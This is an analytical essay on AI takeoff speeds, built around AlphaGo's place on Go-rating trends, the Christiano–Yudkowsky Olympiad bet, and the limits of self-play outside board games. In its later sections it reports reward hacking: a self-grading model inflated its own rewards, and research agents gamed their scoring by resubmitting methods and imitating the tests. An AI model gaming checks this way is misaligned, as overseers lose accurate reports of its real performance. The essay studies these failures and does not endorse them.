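Learned evaluation took more than six years from AlphaZero's announcement to replace hand-written evaluation in the leading chess program, and chess ratings had no break from their trend as large as the one in Go. This fits Christiano's view fairly well. Many people had been improving chess programs for decades, so there was less left for a newcomer to find.

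### Whether ten years counts as a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines how often technologies jump ahead of their trends, using essentially the same method that Christiano used for Go. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. A jump is robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

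AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but only ten events produced large, robust jumps. One was the invention of nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. AI Impacts chose areas where it suspected jumps, so these figures are loose upper limits on how common jumps are in similar technologies. The AI cases were less dramatic. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was not more than ten years ahead of its trend, although the earlier record covered only two years. Go is not among the 21 completed studies.

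Christiano's best guess of ten years therefore falls on the line between an ordinary advance and a moderate discontinuity. But AI Impacts compares each data point with the one before it, whereas Christiano added up everything DeepMind achieved in Go. The table divides his total among the AlphaGo programs, using DeepMind's approximate ratings and a rate of 200 points a year. It makes no deduction for hardware and rounds times to the nearest half-year or so.

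| Program | Date | Elo | Gain, in years of earlier progress | Years since previous program | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best program of 2012 | 2012 | 2,000 | – | – | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,100 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,700 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,800 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | October 2017 | 5,200 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

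None of the four steps was close to ten years ahead of the earlier trend. AlphaGo Zero, whose training run Yudkowsky found striking, was about a year ahead of where the trend would have led from AlphaGo Master. If other programs had barely improved between 2012 and 2015, AlphaGo Fan's lead would be about five years, and the four leads would total about 13 years. It is reasonable to treat the four programs as one advance because they came from one project in two years. In that case, Go probably counts as a moderate discontinuity, though far smaller than the large ones.

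"Awesome AlphaZero", a short entry in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, discusses the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity, at least in the ability to play several games with one system. AI Impacts had not investigated whether this was true, or whether anyone had worked on that ability before. It added that a single discontinuity, at a time when AI was advancing on many fronts, would not much raise the chance of another in any particular place.

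According to the entry, AI Impacts would expect more discontinuities around AGI if it found that recent AI progress included at least one jump of more than ten years on a measure that earlier researchers had put some effort into. It would then also give more weight to the popular expectation of sudden progress, even without a good explicit argument for it.

Go meets the second condition because people had worked on Go programs for decades, even if Christiano is right that they had little money. Whether it meets the first depends on a year or two of Elo points and on how one groups the AlphaGo programs. The case for a discontinuity in Go is stronger than AI Impacts' entry suggests, and much stronger than the case in chess.

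### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano did not think AlphaGo contradicted his view, and he objected when Yudkowsky kept treating it as though it did. He wanted Yudkowsky to name an upcoming development in AI that a believer in gradual progress should not expect. Yudkowsky said he had already named several things that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. Two examples were the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model, but neither would settle the question soon.

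In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal soon at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students with six problems over two days. Christiano recorded their odds a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

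In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced gold-medal results on the International Math Olympiad. According to the announcement Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI's experimental language model scored 35 of 42 points in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability Christiano had, so the result doubles the odds in favour of whatever produced Yudkowsky's forecast. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (92% against 84%). Christiano had said in advance that losing might move him from a 30% chance of a fast takeoff to 50%. Doubling the odds would move him slightly less, to 46%.

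But he also warned that the bet would mostly test his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. Few people had invested in the field, and it had little economic value, so the bet did not test his claim that progress is smooth where many people compete. He later recalled, on the page for a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had at first thought a gold medal by 2025 was completely out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, without any news about AI. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote that public AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

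The 2025 IMO was a poor measure of AI progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems both models solved were no harder than ones AI had solved before, while the sixth, which neither solved, was exceptionally difficult. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and the 2025 results did not count against that forecast. He had also worked out how many years early AI's success at Go came, but nobody can do the same for the gold medal because AI theorem proving had almost no earlier trend.

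## Whether such fast learning is possible outside board games

AlphaZero's fast learning depended on several features of board games. DeepMind could give the program exact rules and apply them with very little computation. Both players see the whole board, every game ends in an unambiguous result, and self-play supplies an opponent exactly as strong as the learner. Few tasks outside games have all of these features, and losing any one of them impairs training in a different way.

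### What the training loop needs

Without exact rules, a program must search using its own predictions of what would happen, and a search for high values tends to favour moves whose results it has overestimated. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves and played as well as AlphaZero, but it still trained on a simulator that applied the real rules perfectly.

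The rules must also be quick to run. AlphaZero finished about 1,400 chess games a second during its nine-hour run. In a drug trial, by contrast, each patient might take six months to respond. A larger budget pays for more patients, but researchers need the results of one trial to design the next, so a hundred rounds of learning would take fifty years, even with faster chips.

Hidden information causes a different problem. A poker player can't see the opponent's hand, so the program's estimate v has to average over all the hands the opponent might hold, and the search has no single position to start from. The best play also depends on what the opponent has worked out about the player's hand, which is why good players bluff. Programs have beaten poker professionals, but with methods designed for hidden information.

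The result z matters because it corrects the network's own estimates. *Soft-SVeRL*, a 2026 paper on language models, shows what can happen without such a correction. When one model both wrote and graded answers, the grader drifted towards approving almost everything. The model could raise its reward by grading more generously, without writing better answers. Over 400 training steps, the model's score on a test of following instructions fell by about 19 points, to well below where it had started.

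Finally, an evenly matched opponent keeps the results informative. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, so the results don't show which moves were good. If the chance of winning is p and there are no draws, the variance of the result is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for a player who wins one game in a hundred.

Playing only against itself also leaves a program with blind spots. In 2023, a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave reported training a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program that learned by self-play. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to ordinary amateurs. Its best-known trick is to let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a ring, then surround the ring and capture it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's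 help.

In 2024, some of the same researchers tried three defences: training KataGo on such positions, alternating many rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Self-play had made KataGo superhuman against opponents who play in the usual way, but it could still make mistakes that a decent amateur would avoid, which matters most in fields where somebody is looking for weaknesses.

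### The closed-system objection

In his 2017 post on AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything from play. He replied that people had all the rules too, and still needed centuries to learn to play well. He argued that anyone who expected slow progress would have to assume that the wider world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that can pass centuries of human learning in three days. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning one that ends the world if it is false, and wanted people to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

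This is a good argument about learning speed. People had plenty of experience of Go. If ten million people each play 20 games a year, that makes 200 million games a year, more than the 140 million in AlphaZero's longest run. But each person learns from only a tiny share of those games and passes on what they can by teaching, whereas AlphaZero trained one network on all of its games. So although AlphaZero learns little from each game, it combines experience much better than a community of people can.

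The argument applies much less to gathering data. A Go program creates new data by computing, so more chips give it more experience. An AI that read every completed drug trial in an afternoon might find a great deal that people had missed, but it would not know the result of a trial that nobody had run. The assumption Yudkowsky wanted people to write down is plainly true for some questions, but it is harder to say how many important questions are like this.

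People who find the comparison with AlphaZero useful can reply that an AI needs only to learn new subjects much faster than people do, not to know everything at the start, and that it could run thousands of experiments at once. That could speed up science enormously. But the AI would need laboratories and materials on a large scale, which take time to acquire and are hard to hide. It would also have to wait whenever one experiment depended on the result of another.

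In his 2021 comments on *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky also argued that early humans could not hear the rules of Go and play at a superhuman level after a day of practice, but developers could attach that ability to an early general AI. The AI could use self-play for tasks that suit it and learn in other ways elsewhere. So this kind of learning would matter as long as some important tasks have answers that are much easier to check than to find, even if not everything resembles Go.

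### Self-play in mathematics and programming

Mathematics is one such field, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's method to it in AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof writes proofs in the formal language Lean. Its "position" is an unfinished proof, and its "move" is a tactic, a short command that changes what remains to be proved. A network suggests tactics and estimates how much work is left, and a tree search tries them out. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score better.

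This gives AlphaProof exact rules, complete information and a definite result, but no opponent. It also has no starting position from which practice would lead to all of mathematics, so it needs a supply of problems. DeepMind used a language model to translate about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

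AlphaProof also started with a good deal of human knowledge. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. The main training took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. AlphaZero used fewer than 2,000 chip-days, on much older chips, to generate all its chess training games.

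At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand, and for each problem it solved, AlphaProof trained on variants for two to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

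More computation helped AlphaProof, but with diminishing returns. On a collection of past Olympiad problems, it solved 53.9% with an average of 50 chip-days per problem and 58.3% with 500. It solved 75.7% of the number theory problems but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

Hubert and colleagues noted that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, while research mathematics also requires new ones. AI has since made considerable progress on research problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups. But language models learn from human writing before they attempt such problems, so these results don't show that AI could get this far by learning from the rules alone.

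Genewein and colleagues also think AI developers may overcome a shortage of good training data fairly smoothly, by training systems on data the systems generate themselves. Experiments on self-play with language models suggest that this is possible but harder than in Go. Often, one copy of a model sets problems and another tries to solve them. The setter earns a reward for problems that the solver finds difficult but sometimes solves. These problems are meant to challenge the solver as an evenly matched opponent would.

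In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) investigated why such training tends to stall. In long runs on Lean theorems, the setter learned to produce needlessly complicated problems. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. The solver could prove many of these problems, but this helped it little with the target theorems. A chess program cannot fail in quite this way because winning the game is itself the goal, whereas a practice problem is useful only if the solver learns from it.

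Their remedy was a third copy of the model, the Guide, which gives each problem a score g for relevance and clarity. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the setter's reward before rescaling is

R = (1 − s) · g

So a problem that the solver proves in 2 of 8 attempts, with a Guide score of 0.8, gets a reward of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch.

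With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters eventually solved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. The small model needed 6.3 million attempts in training to do so. From its progress, Bailey and colleagues estimated that it would level off at 67.1% of the theorems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. That difference is small given that the estimates vary by about 1.1 points. The researchers had also written the Guide's instructions by reading generated problems and looking for flaws, so the method still relied partly on human judgement.

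Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that when a model learned through self-play to predict the output of computer programs, training broke down irreversibly unless the problems were filtered, whichever reward the model received. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) had more success with programs in the language Rust, where formal proofs of correctness gave a reward that the model could not cheat. Its results improved steadily with more generated problems and more rounds of training.

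*Explorer-Zero* (2026) extended self-play to long tasks in simulated environments and rewarded the model for completing part of a task. On AppWorld, one of its three test environments, the model completed 59.67% of tasks, close to the 62.65% it reached when trained on tasks written by people. So self-play can now replace much of the human work of writing training tasks, at least where software can check the answers. But these models all began with human text and improved gradually, and none repeated AlphaZero's rise from random play to superhuman skill, though companies with far more computing power may get further.

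### Which parts of AI research resemble a game

Christiano partly agrees with Yudkowsky. He accepts that progress would be extremely fast if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at chess. Their dispute therefore depends more on how closely AI research resembles a board game than on how closely the world as a whole does.

Some AI research resembles a board game in that results can be checked quickly. A computer can measure within minutes whether new code runs faster on a chip, and researchers can often train a small model and test whether it has improved in under an hour. Other experiments, such as a full-size training run for a new design, take weeks. Some questions, including which research problems are worth pursuing, have no agreed test.

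Two papers from August 2026 show how differently AI performs on these kinds of work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small language models. Several tests already existed for each behaviour. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each for about half an hour on a single chip and building on those that scored well.

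The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen. For seven of the failures, 28 people with AI safety experience had also proposed ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. But the agents' ability to try again easily is what makes this work resemble self-play.

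The agents also looked for weaknesses in the scoring. Chen and colleagues detected and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the tests. Improving the score on only one test did not produce methods that worked more widely, so the researchers used three to five tests for each failure. A Go program does not need these precautions because the rules determine who won.

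The second paper concerns work that is much harder to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked language models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with the judgements of experienced researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

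This test has its own weakness because its correct answers are people's opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right. A training loop would face the same problem, since rewarding a model for agreeing with experts could teach it to match their judgement but would give it no clear way to surpass them.

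Models do much better at choosing experiments when they can see the results. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts directed the same coding agent on eight AI research tasks, with up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. The best human attempt needed about 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models' advantage had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results had doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, and this rate was not increasing.

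Jaffe and Sherburn set the research problems themselves and chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. Agents have had more trouble with open-ended projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) found that agents could manage the computing and debug their experiments without help, and that their first hypotheses were sensible. But when the experiments contradicted those hypotheses, the agents made small changes instead of rethinking their approach.

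Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Chen and colleagues found that methods the agents developed on small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early trial on a far more capable model, an AI agent used only about 2,400 training examples to bring an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released version's scores on the same ten failures. So AI can already do much of its learning through small, fast experiments when a problem has good tests.

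Progress is much slower when only a full-size run can settle a question. If each run takes three weeks and can't start until the previous one ends, a laboratory can complete about 17 in a year. If an AI chose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as people do, it would learn about as much from those 17 runs as people would from 40.
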